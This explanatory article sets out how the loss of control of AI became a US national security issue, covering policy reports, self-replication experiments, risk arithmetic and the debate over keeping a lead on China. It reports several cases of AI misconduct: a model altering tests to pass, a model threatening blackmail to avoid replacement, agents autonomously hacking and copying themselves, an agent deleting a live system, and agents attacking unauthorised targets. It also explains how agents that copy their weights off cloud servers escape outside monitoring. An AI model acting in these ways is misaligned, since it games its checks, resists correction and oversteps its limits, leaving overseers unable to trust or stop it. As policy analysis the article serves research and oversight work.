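# Loss of control of AI as a threat to US national security

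## What loss of control means and how it became a security question

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced this worry in the early decades of computing. In the 2020s, some American researchers, companies and advocates began to present loss of control to policymakers in Washington as a threat to national security. They argued that an advanced system that escaped its makers' control would endanger the United States no matter who had built it, including a laboratory in China. People now use this argument to support two policies that are in tension: competition with China, above all through export controls on the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, and narrow cooperation with China on catastrophic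 risks.

The debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the systems that may follow it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly every field.

### Loss of control, misalignment and misuse

An example of loss of control would be an AI agent, a program that works through long tasks with little supervision, copying itself onto servers its developer does not run and continuing to operate after the developer tries to switch it off. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers and colleagues published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, singles out such copying because it removes most of the operators' means of modifying or stopping the model.

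Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers meant it to pursue. The American company Anthropic wanted its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write working software, but the model occasionally altered the tests so that failed work appeared to pass, even when told not to. Misuse is when a person or state deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. A terrorist who gets a chatbot to explain how to culture a dangerous virus is misusing it, and the chatbot is doing what its user asked.

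These dangers overlap but are distinct. Misalignment need not end in loss of control, because a developer who notices doctored tests can retrain or withdraw the model. Loss of control can also occur without misalignment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, counts an ordinary malfunction as a possible trigger. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system having gained it. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, since someone could instruct a system to evade oversight.

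Misalignment gets most of the attention because it can arise without ill will on anyone's part. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule. The system is a neural network, a mathematical structure with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, and much of its training now works by reward. The system attempts a task, a person or an automated check scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The algorithm uses only the score, which is a stand-in for what the developers want. In one experiment, researchers used human ratings to train a robotic arm to grasp objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which the raters mistook for a grasp and rewarded. Researchers call this reward hacking. Misalignment can also arise when the scoring rule is sound. Another team trained an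 agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards throughout training, so nothing in training had favoured the intended goal over the accidental one.

The coin experiment also explains why defence analysts treat misalignment as more than unreliability. Tests that resemble the training conditions will not expose the wrong goal, and war creates many conditions that the system was not trained for. Greater capability may make the problem worse. In an example from CNAS, a targeting system has learned to pick out the wrong targets, and a more capable version would be better at finding them.

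None of this shows that a catastrophic loss of control is likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers, names three conditions for one: an AI system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

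Definitions of loss of control differ, which matters for legislators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any case in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if they later regain control. Bengio and his co-authors reserve the term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is far broader. It includes systems that merely operate beyond the scope their designers intended, which would cover a great deal of buggy software.

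Stix and colleagues worry that such looseness will produce false alarms and hide real warnings. They propose a scale with three degrees, based on how many people an event harms, how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. They separate deviation from bounded loss of control using the economic threshold by which the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies identify national-level events. They concede that their boundaries are inexact, and economic cost is a crude measure for some of these outcomes. Still, the threshold is a usable way to decide when a misbehaving AI system has become a national problem rather than a company's.

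### What security status brings

Once officials accept that a danger threatens national security, different people take charge of it. In Congress, the armed services and intelligence committees take it up. In the White House, it can reach the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet members weigh a crisis before the president decides. RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, already runs exercises called "Day After AGI" in which players act as the Principals Committee and recommend a government response.

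The money and the legal powers differ too. The annual defence authorisation act is one of the few large bills that Congress passes every year. According to CNAS, the AI provisions in the 2026 act require the Defense Department to develop standard methods for assessing AI models and set up a senior committee on advanced AI policy, and require the intelligence agencies to create standards for testing models before they buy them. CNAS also recommends that the Pentagon's and the intelligence agencies' research arms fund alignment research that companies neglect. The government can also use export controls and claim priority for scarce goods under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the federal rules for putting defence-related orders first. Suppliers must fill an order with a "DX rating", the system's highest priority, before others.

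Treating loss of control as a security question brings secrecy. Officials can share intelligence about foreign laboratories with one another and put findings in a classified annex, but most people who understand frontier AI work for private companies, and many lack the security clearance to see this material. CNAS therefore recommends giving security clearances to a reserve of outside experts before a crisis.

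Treating loss of control as a security question does not guarantee caution. The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An office responsible for military advantage may conclude from a warning about loss of control that it should field better AI sooner.

Safety advocates sought to have loss of control treated as a security question anyway, largely because of Washington's growing concern about China. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo, a critic of American chip policy, writes that specialists who in 2021 and 2022 wanted to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI came to focus on China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse it or reach AGI first. The first sweeping chip export controls followed in October 2022. By the summer of 2024, the American security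 community was "virtually unanimous" that the United States must remain the leader in AI, according to *The National Insecurity of AI* by Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of great-power conflict. He added that nobody knew how likely the gravest risks were, or what to do about them.

Meanwhile, general arguments for regulation were losing support. Axios (2025) described broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China and reported that the Trump administration and Congress intended to regulate the industry lightly. The Group of Seven's 2025 statement on AI focused almost exclusively on benefits, which Lawfare called a marked pivot from the group's earlier concern with risk. Anton Leicht writes in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that in 2023 an advocate could pitch AI safety to a conservative as national security and to a liberal as a way to rein in big technology companies, but that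 AI safety has since acquired a reputation as Biden-era regulation. The security argument was attractive in these conditions because lawmakers who distrusted regulation and feared China could accept it without changing their minds about either.

### From the Gladstone report to RAND's list

The first prominent document to make the case came out of a State Department contract. According to TIME, one of the department's bureaus invited bids in October 2022 for a study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. Gladstone AI, a small American company whose founders had briefed the bureau, won the contract. The resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), followed in February 2024, after thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies and AI laboratories. Its views are the authors' and not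 the government's, according to a disclaimer on the first page, though it has since been called a "State Department report".

Harris and colleagues focused the study on two dangers, weaponisation and loss of control, which they linked through proliferation. Weak security at American laboratories could let a foreign power steal the most advanced systems and use them against the United States, and as such systems spread, someone could lose control of one in more places. A single set of measures could therefore address both dangers. They proposed starting with export controls and interim safeguards to buy time. The United States would then create a federal agency with the power to license AI development, and establish emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. Finally, an international agency would verify that other countries followed the same rules.

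The Gladstone report measured the time gained using a "breakout timeline", the period an actor would need to train a system from scratch to match the current best. Its worked example aimed to keep that period at eighteen months for a model equal to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading system. The report acknowledged that both the timing and the degree of risk were highly uncertain. According to a news story carried by KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, staff at leading laboratories privately put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024 at between 4% and 20%. The report cautioned that these were informal guesses and probably biased. No such event occurred that year, but with estimates that low, its absence is little evidence of whether they were accurate.

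Nine months later, the emphasis had shifted to speed. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, listed AGI first among its ten key recommendations. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense assign a DX rating to the supplies they needed. The AGI recommendation would use the money and powers that come with security status to build AGI faster, but it contains no provision for keeping the resulting system under control.

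Mitre (2025), of RAND, presented *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on March 25, 2025, drawing on a paper he had written with Joel Predd. He said AGI might yield a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to strike back. It might shift the balance of power towards whichever states adopted it best, teach non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, or become an independent actor. Pursuing it might also make countries unstable and quick to strike, whether or not the technology lived up to expectations.

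Loss of control falls under the category of AI as an independent actor. Jim Mitre described a misaligned AGI that escapes onto the internet and, in the extreme case, resists being turned off because that would prevent it from achieving its objectives. He gave no probability and called the pace of progress uncertain, but argued that AGI was plausible enough, and its consequences grave enough, for the government to plan for it. In a video accompanying the testimony, he listed loss of control and a Chinese technological surprise among the contingencies that officials should prepare for. Preparing for one can hinder preparing for the other, because the usual response to falling behind is to develop AI faster.

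People have taken four positions on that tension. Some hold that the United States must stay ahead of China, partly so that its developers can take the time to be careful. Others want to stop racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the effort to be first weakens safety practices and could cause humanity to lose control of AI altogether. A third group favors deterrence, in which each power threatens to disable a rival's AI project if it becomes reckless. A fourth rejects the security framing itself. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this framing lowers the safety standards AI systems must meet and so leaves the country weaker.

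## Why a failure in any country's laboratory could endanger the United States

Advocates of staying ahead of China, of slowing down and of deterring reckless projects all rely on the claim that a loss of control abroad would hurt Americans too. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report written for the American national security community, Richard Danzig warned that AI systems, pathogens and computer viruses that other countries let loose by accident "could become as much our problem as theirs". He argued that the threat of retaliation, which can discourage deliberate attacks, cannot prevent accidents. He also expected powerful technologies to spread to countries that would spend less on safety than the United States does.

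Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, carried the idea over to superintelligence. If one state, hurrying to get ahead, "inadvertently loses control of its AI, it jeopardizes the security of all states", they wrote. Laid out in steps, this shared-vulnerability argument runs as follows:

1. A highly capable AI system may escape the control of the laboratory that built it.
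2. The effects would not stop at that country's borders.
3. American defences could not reliably contain them.
4. The care that foreign laboratories take is therefore an American security interest.

The first premise requires only that an escape be possible, but Stix and colleagues describe how it might become likely. Given the commercial and strategic pressures, they find it implausible that society will avoid drifting into a "state of vulnerability". In that state, a capable system would have, or could easily get, so much access and so many resources that a malfunction or a misaligned goal would be enough to set off a loss of control.

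The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that care reduces the risk of losing control. There is some reason to think it does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that developers may be tempted to gain an advantage by interrupting their AI systems less and spending less computing power on supervising them. Care slows development, so a laboratory can skimp on it to move faster. But if no amount of care would keep a superintelligence under control, it would be in the American interest for nobody to build one, and more careful Chinese laboratories would help little. An interest in foreign caution also doesn't give Washington any way to bring it about.

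### How the harm could reach Americans

The most direct way for an AI that escaped control in a foreign laboratory to reach the United States is over computer networks. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) started a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) on a machine in Canada. They gave it a single instruction to break into another server, install a working copy of itself there, and have the copy do the same to the next server. Two hours and 41 minutes later, copies had reached the United States, Finland and India. Each break-in exploited a different weakness, and no person intervened after the start.

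The researchers made this easy by giving every target one simple flaw and no defences. They also told the model to copy itself, so the experiment measures whether a model can spread, not whether it would try. Even so, the model copied itself in only a third of the laboratory trials in which it did not refuse the task. Each copy also needed a data-centre chip, and far fewer machines could run a much larger frontier model. But when Air and colleagues had Anthropic's models break in and install the Chinese model's parameters, the success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

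A system that spreads is also hard to stop at its source. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm released into an isolated test network and run by a model small enough for one graphics processor. Individual break-in attempts often failed, but the surviving copies kept cycling through difficult targets until an attempt succeeded. The systems in both experiments were far from superintelligent.

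Once on American networks, a runaway agent could damage infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "patch lag" in power and water systems, where known weaknesses stay open for years or even decades because operators cannot interrupt service to install a fix or the company that wrote the software has closed. Some of the equipment at risk, such as large transformers, can take years to replace. They raise these problems as a danger from terrorists, but an AI agent could use the same weaknesses, and it could do harm without a hostile goal. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) warns that a self-copying agent that ignored its resource limits could use so much capacity that other critical services fail. The damage could even begin outside the United States, since, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues, shared infrastructure, data flows and supply chains expose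 even well-governed countries to failures elsewhere. This route requires considerable hacking skill, or critical services that happen to depend on the systems that fail, but it does not require superintelligence.

Americans may also bring a flawed foreign model into the country themselves by downloading it. In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Remler (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that have formidable systems and release them for anyone to download. An American company can withdraw a misbehaving model that it hosts, but nobody can recall downloaded copies, and American defenders can neither track nor cut off a model running on a user's own machines. Further training can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, which are often weak in Chinese models to begin with. Remler reports that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times more likely to follow malicious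 instructions than agents built on American models.

Most of Remler's evidence is about misuse, and he acknowledges that uncontrolled behaviour may not be unique to Chinese systems. Misuse is relevant because a person can cause a loss of control on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues think one person would be enough to release a capable agent without safeguards. They cite ChaosGPT, an agent that someone instructed to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but a more capable agent with the same instructions might succeed.

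The worst damage from a military accident could come from the response to it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of one of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which current and former officials and analysts faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody could trace. The players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They did not believe the government could do both. In the second half of the game, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

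RAND's staff wrote that scenario, so it is evidence of how officials might react, not of how likely the event is. But the confusion it describes can happen without advanced AI. CNAS notes that in 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which relied on conventional software, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The victims were on the American side, and no one took it for an attack. A similar mistake between American and Chinese forces during a crisis would be much harder to explain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that wars among smaller countries could also make someone more likely to deploy a misaligned system, though it describes the evidence for this as weaker than for the other dangers it considers.

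The gravest danger is a permanent loss of human control, which does require superintelligence or something close to it. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer that hands AI research over to AI entirely. It could run ten thousand copies of a system that works at a hundred times human pace, and even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. They write that with existing safeguards, losing control of such a process is "highly likely and the default". Rendall and colleagues explain why nobody could then shut the system down. It could spread copies of itself, persuade people to keep it running, or send its designs to foreign governments that had little to lose, so the danger would hardly depend on which country's laboratory had failed.

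Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a slow loss of control, in which companies and armed forces come to depend on automated decisions until switching them off would be too disruptive. This could happen without superintelligence or a laboratory accident, so more careful laboratories would do little to prevent it.

The routes that are plausible with current technology lead to serious damage that a country could recover from. The claim that *all* states are in jeopardy rests mainly on the route experts know least about.

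### The arithmetic of several projects

The argument has a simple mathematical core. Suppose that several AI projects are under way, that project *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of ending in a catastrophic loss of control, and that the outcomes are independent, meaning that one project's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that every project avoids disaster is the product of the individual chances of avoiding it. The chance of at least one disaster is whatever remains:

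total risk = 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *pₙ*)

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula and are not estimates. If an American project has a 5% risk of failure, a Chinese project has a 10% risk, and either failure would harm Americans, the total risk starts at 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%.

| Invented case | US project | Chinese project | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
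| Halve the US risk only | 2.5% | 10% | 12.25% |
| Halve the Chinese risk only | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| Halve both | 2.5% | 5% | about 7.4% |

Even if the American project were perfectly safe, Americans would still face a 10% risk from the Chinese one, which is the point advocates want policymakers to see. Halving the Chinese risk helps more than halving the American risk only because the example sets the Chinese risk higher. If the two numbers were swapped, halving the American risk would help more. Cutting the American risk by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.90 points, and the same cut to the Chinese risk lowers it by 0.95, so the table does not show that Chinese safety matters more than American safety.

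If ten independent projects each had a 5% chance of losing control of their AI, a figure chosen only for illustration, the combined chance of at least one failure would be about 40%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, although only a few developers work at the frontier. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "global Russian roulette" for a situation in which several powers each accept such a gamble. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

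Independence is the formula's weakest assumption. Remler describes how Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice known as adversarial distillation. CNAS adds that a misaligned model that helps to build its successors could pass its flaws on to them. Two projects that use the same methods may share a defect that neither has noticed, and in that case they would tend to fail together. For two projects, the formula that always holds is:

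total risk = *p₁* + *p₂* − the chance that both fail

In the invented example, the chance that both projects fail is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, if they are independent. If a shared flaw raises that chance to 4% and leaves each project's own risk unchanged, the chance that at least one fails falls from 14.5% to 11%, because more of the failures coincide. But a double failure becomes eight times as likely, and it would leave neither country with a trustworthy AI system to use against the runaway ones. CNAS uses similar reasoning to recommend that the Pentagon buy from at least two independent developers, because one dominant model could be a single point of failure and a model can reliably check another only if the two are independent.

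Copying also affects how much American safety research reduces the total risk. If Chinese laboratories adopted an American safety method along with American capabilities, the method could halve both countries' risks, bringing the total to 7.4% instead of 12.25%. If they copied the capabilities without the safeguards, American progress could push the Chinese risk above 10%. Remler's findings on capable Chinese models with weak safeguards point towards the second possibility, though they concern misuse more than loss of control.

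### Would the damage spread, and would defences hold?

The table assumed that every Chinese failure would hurt Americans, but many would not. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A similar mishap in Hangzhou might go unnoticed in the United States. Suppose that only one Chinese failure in five reached the United States, and every American failure did. The Chinese project's contribution would drop from 10% to 2%, and the total to 6.9%. Halving the American risk would then cut the total to about 4.5%, while halving the Chinese risk would cut it only to about 6%. These numbers are as invented as the others, but they show how much the result depends on the second premise. That premise is strongest for the worst failures, since nobody could confine a permanent loss of human control to one country, and weakest for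 ordinary ones.

RAND's exercise gives some support to the third premise, that American defences would not hold. Many players judged that existing capabilities could not cope with the attack, and that an effective response to rogue agents that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible. They wanted a way to analyse unfamiliar AI systems quickly, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. However, the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread worldwide, which is the hardest case for a defender.

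The last-resort options for stopping a rogue AI look poor. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined knocking out electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI to fight the rogue system. Vermeer found that none of these was reliable and that all risked catastrophic side effects, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

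Defences built in advance may work better. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more hopeful RAND paper, which argues that engineers could design practical safeguards for American infrastructure even against a superintelligence. Well-behaved AI systems might also hold off a rogue one. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* discusses the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's idea that aligned systems could fight for control just as hard as a misaligned one. But people who insisted on approving each move could lose to an opponent acting at superhuman speed, so winning might require handing the whole defence over to machines. And if the defending systems had been trained by the same flawed methods as the rogue one, they might not be well behaved either.

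Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. The United States government can do much of this without anyone else's consent, which is an advantage over trying to persuade foreign laboratories to be careful. To the extent that it works, such preparation makes American safety less dependent on decisions made in Beijing or Hangzhou, and it also helps against accidents at home.

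### Would warning come in time?

Most defences work better with early warning. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether outsiders could detect a loss of control from public information. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and open-source intelligence, and identified 12 kinds of trace that an uncontrolled system might leave, including unexplained connections to outside servers and stated reasons that do not match its actions. They thought such monitoring was worth building immediately, but concluded that public information alone could not reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

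Bollinger and colleagues found that the most reliable place to observe an agent was the traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models. An agent that relies on one of these companies must send each step of its reasoning through it. An agent that copies its own parameters to a new machine and runs there does not have to, and the copies in the experiment by Air and colleagues ran this way. An agent from a Chinese laboratory would be harder still for the United States to observe, because Chinese companies would probably hold the most useful records. Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed case of loss of control to test their methods on.

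Experts disagree about whether developers would notice a loss of control in time. Rendall and colleagues point out that a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to deceive its makers until they could no longer correct it. Stix and colleagues expect it to be hard or impossible to determine beforehand whether deploying a given system would lead directly to a loss of control. The first sign to reach Washington may be ambiguous. An exercise described in *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, opened with unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory and later added hints of foreign interference. Late or unclear warnings strengthen the case for preventing failures at the source, but they also make it harder for one government to know whether another is taking precautions, and therefore to act on its interest in those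 precautions.

### The same argument from the other side

The argument applies to laboratories in any country, so it also gives China a security interest in how carefully laboratories in San Francisco work. Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, written for an American military audience, predicts that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions and in a number of ways.

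Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse," in which several developers each judge for themselves whether a system is safe to build, and the least cautious one determines the outcome. That developer could be Chinese, but it could also be an American company hurrying to beat its domestic rivals, or a Pentagon office following a strategy that accepts imperfect alignment in order to move faster. Americans who focus on Chinese laboratories usually assume that those laboratories are less careful, a factual claim that the shared-vulnerability argument does not establish.

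Other countries have already concluded that a failure in a foreign laboratory could endanger them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which considers how countries should respond to their dependence on foreign AI, says that announcements from OpenAI, Meta and other American companies have increased fears about frontier models. The companies suggested that their models could carry out cyberattacks unsupervised, and some models were said to have left their laboratory's control. The paper treats that last claim sceptically, but governments act on such fears.

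China would have a stronger grievance if the United States set out to reach superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would respond to an American "Manhattan Project" with countermeasures, including sabotage, because China would be at the mercy of the United States if the project succeeded, and both countries could be at the mercy of an uncontrolled system if it failed. If American officials call a reckless Chinese project a threat to the United States, Chinese officials can make the same complaint about an American one.

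## The case for keeping a lead over China

Advocates of an American lead deny that the two countries' laboratories are equivalent, even if Americans and Chinese have the same complaint about each other's. American institutions can supervise a laboratory in San Francisco but have no authority over one in Hangzhou. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, made this case to a House committee in June 2025. He wrote in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because the country also had to get safety right.

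Clark's case was partly political. He argued that AI systems reflect the societies that build them, so systems from an authoritarian state would carry authoritarianism with them. He also pointed to what he called accident risk, the risk that AI systems do things their makers did not intend. In his example, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that the set-up was extreme and that nobody had seen this behaviour in real use, but he thought it typical of the dangers of powerful AI: "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

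His point was about oversight rather than the models' behaviour, which by his own account was similar across every major laboratory. He asked Congress to fund more testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. He also noted that DeepSeek, unlike the American frontier developers, had published no policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. When Anthropic posed 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 model refused four, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. Like Remler's findings, these results concern misuse more than loss of control.

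American oversight was also weaker in 2025 than Clark's phrase suggests. Anthropic's testing agreement with the government was voluntary, and the company kept full control over whether to release a model. A year later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stricter rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The largest models would undergo compulsory outside testing for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a model that failed.

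The same essay explains how a lead might influence laboratories abroad. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips, safety standards and the economic benefits of AI among its members and denies chips to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting its standards. If the coalition had the best AI, other governments would have a reason to accept its safety rules. Amodei also writes that a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched militarily as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

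### The lead-time argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early version of the safety argument in *Situational Awareness* in 2024: "Every month of lead will matter for safety too." He thought the danger would be greatest if democracies and their rivals ran level while AI systems were rapidly improving AI, because each side would drop its precautions for fear of the other. The reasoning goes as follows:

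1. Two developers are approaching the same dangerous level of capability, and the leader will reach it *L* months before the follower.
2. Extra safety work delays the leader by *s* months.
3. As long as *s* is smaller than *L*, the leader still arrives first.
4. If the two are level, *L* is zero and any delay gives first place to the rival, so a developer determined to be first has a reason to skip the work.

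Arriving first does not make the follower's system safer, so the leader has to use its remaining time to reduce the danger from that system, perhaps by strengthening defences or sharing its safety methods. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built ones. But a leader that spends its whole lead on safety work finishes at the same time as its careless rival, with no time to use those tools. It has to divide the lead between making its own system safe and preparing for the rival's, without knowing exactly how long the lead is.

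### How large the lead is

On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which their makers run on their own servers. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated this gap from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

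With a three-month lead, a developer that kept one month for defences could spend two on extra safety work. The cybersecurity figure would allow five or six months of it. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, so even six months would be well short of that. The gap in his comparison with medieval swordsmen is three years, twelve times the three-month lead.

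These figures depend heavily on how people measure the gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* counts the months between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model to score as well. In mid-2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. The gap for DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, was 9.8 months. This measures how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now, but the lead-time argument requires a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the next level. That could be quite different if progress is speeding up or if the follower runs short of chips.

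The measured gap also depends on the test. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results may be the better guide. Similarly, Clark wrote that the updated R1 appeared to be near the frontier on some public tests but was about six months behind on some of Anthropic's own security tests.

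None of these comparisons covers models that companies have built but not released. A loss of control could begin inside a laboratory, so the most important lead is the one between each side's best in-house systems, which outsiders cannot measure. Published scores may understate the American lead if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, or overstate it if a Chinese company is withholding its best model. Fixed tests can also miss new abilities. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

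A lead in models is also only one kind of lead over China. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asks why Amodei gives model quality so much more weight than manufacturing, energy or engineering talent.

The gap in computing power is far wider than the gap in model scores. In a May 2026 paper on two scenarios for AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic cited an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach only 4% of the total computing capacity of its American rival Nvidia that year. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said Chinese laboratories stay close anyway by obtaining American computing power through smuggling and foreign data centres, and by training their models on the outputs of American ones. If that is right, part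 of China's progress depends on American progress, and a slowdown by American companies could slow Chinese ones too.

### Anthropic's call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei asked AI companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had. He did not ask them to stop training models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack, including the model repository Hugging Face.

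Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for every frontier company to admit permanent outside evaluators, with employee-like access, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and he urged governments to require it of the others. He wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Competition law makes some such agreements risky, so he expected American companies to need targeted antitrust exemptions (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, 2026). He said democratic governments should seek agreements with authoritarian ones to the extent that compliance could be verified. He also urged Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing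 calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

Amodei's essay calls for both a slowdown and tighter restrictions on a competitor, and it connects the two through lead time. He wrote that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. On this view, a longer lead lets democracies slow down more without being overtaken. Chip controls are meant to lengthen the lead, and an agreement with China could make it less necessary. Anthropic had said in June that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but that if one company stopped alone its rivals would race ahead, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*. In his November follow-up, Amodei still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and he wanted to keep the export controls.

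A three-month lead is too short to allow a slowdown of a year or two unless the true lead is much longer than public scores suggest, China also slows down, or Chinese progress falters when American progress does. *America First* argues for the last of these, saying that coordinated pacing by American laboratories would probably slow the developers of open models elsewhere too. If, for illustration, Chinese developers advanced at half speed without new American models to learn from, a three-month lead would last through a six-month American pause. At a quarter of their usual speed, it would last through a pause of a year.

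*America First* admits that this is speculation. It also suggests that companies could slow the release of new capabilities while slowing their internal work much less. That would help preserve the lead but do little to prevent an accident with an unreleased model.

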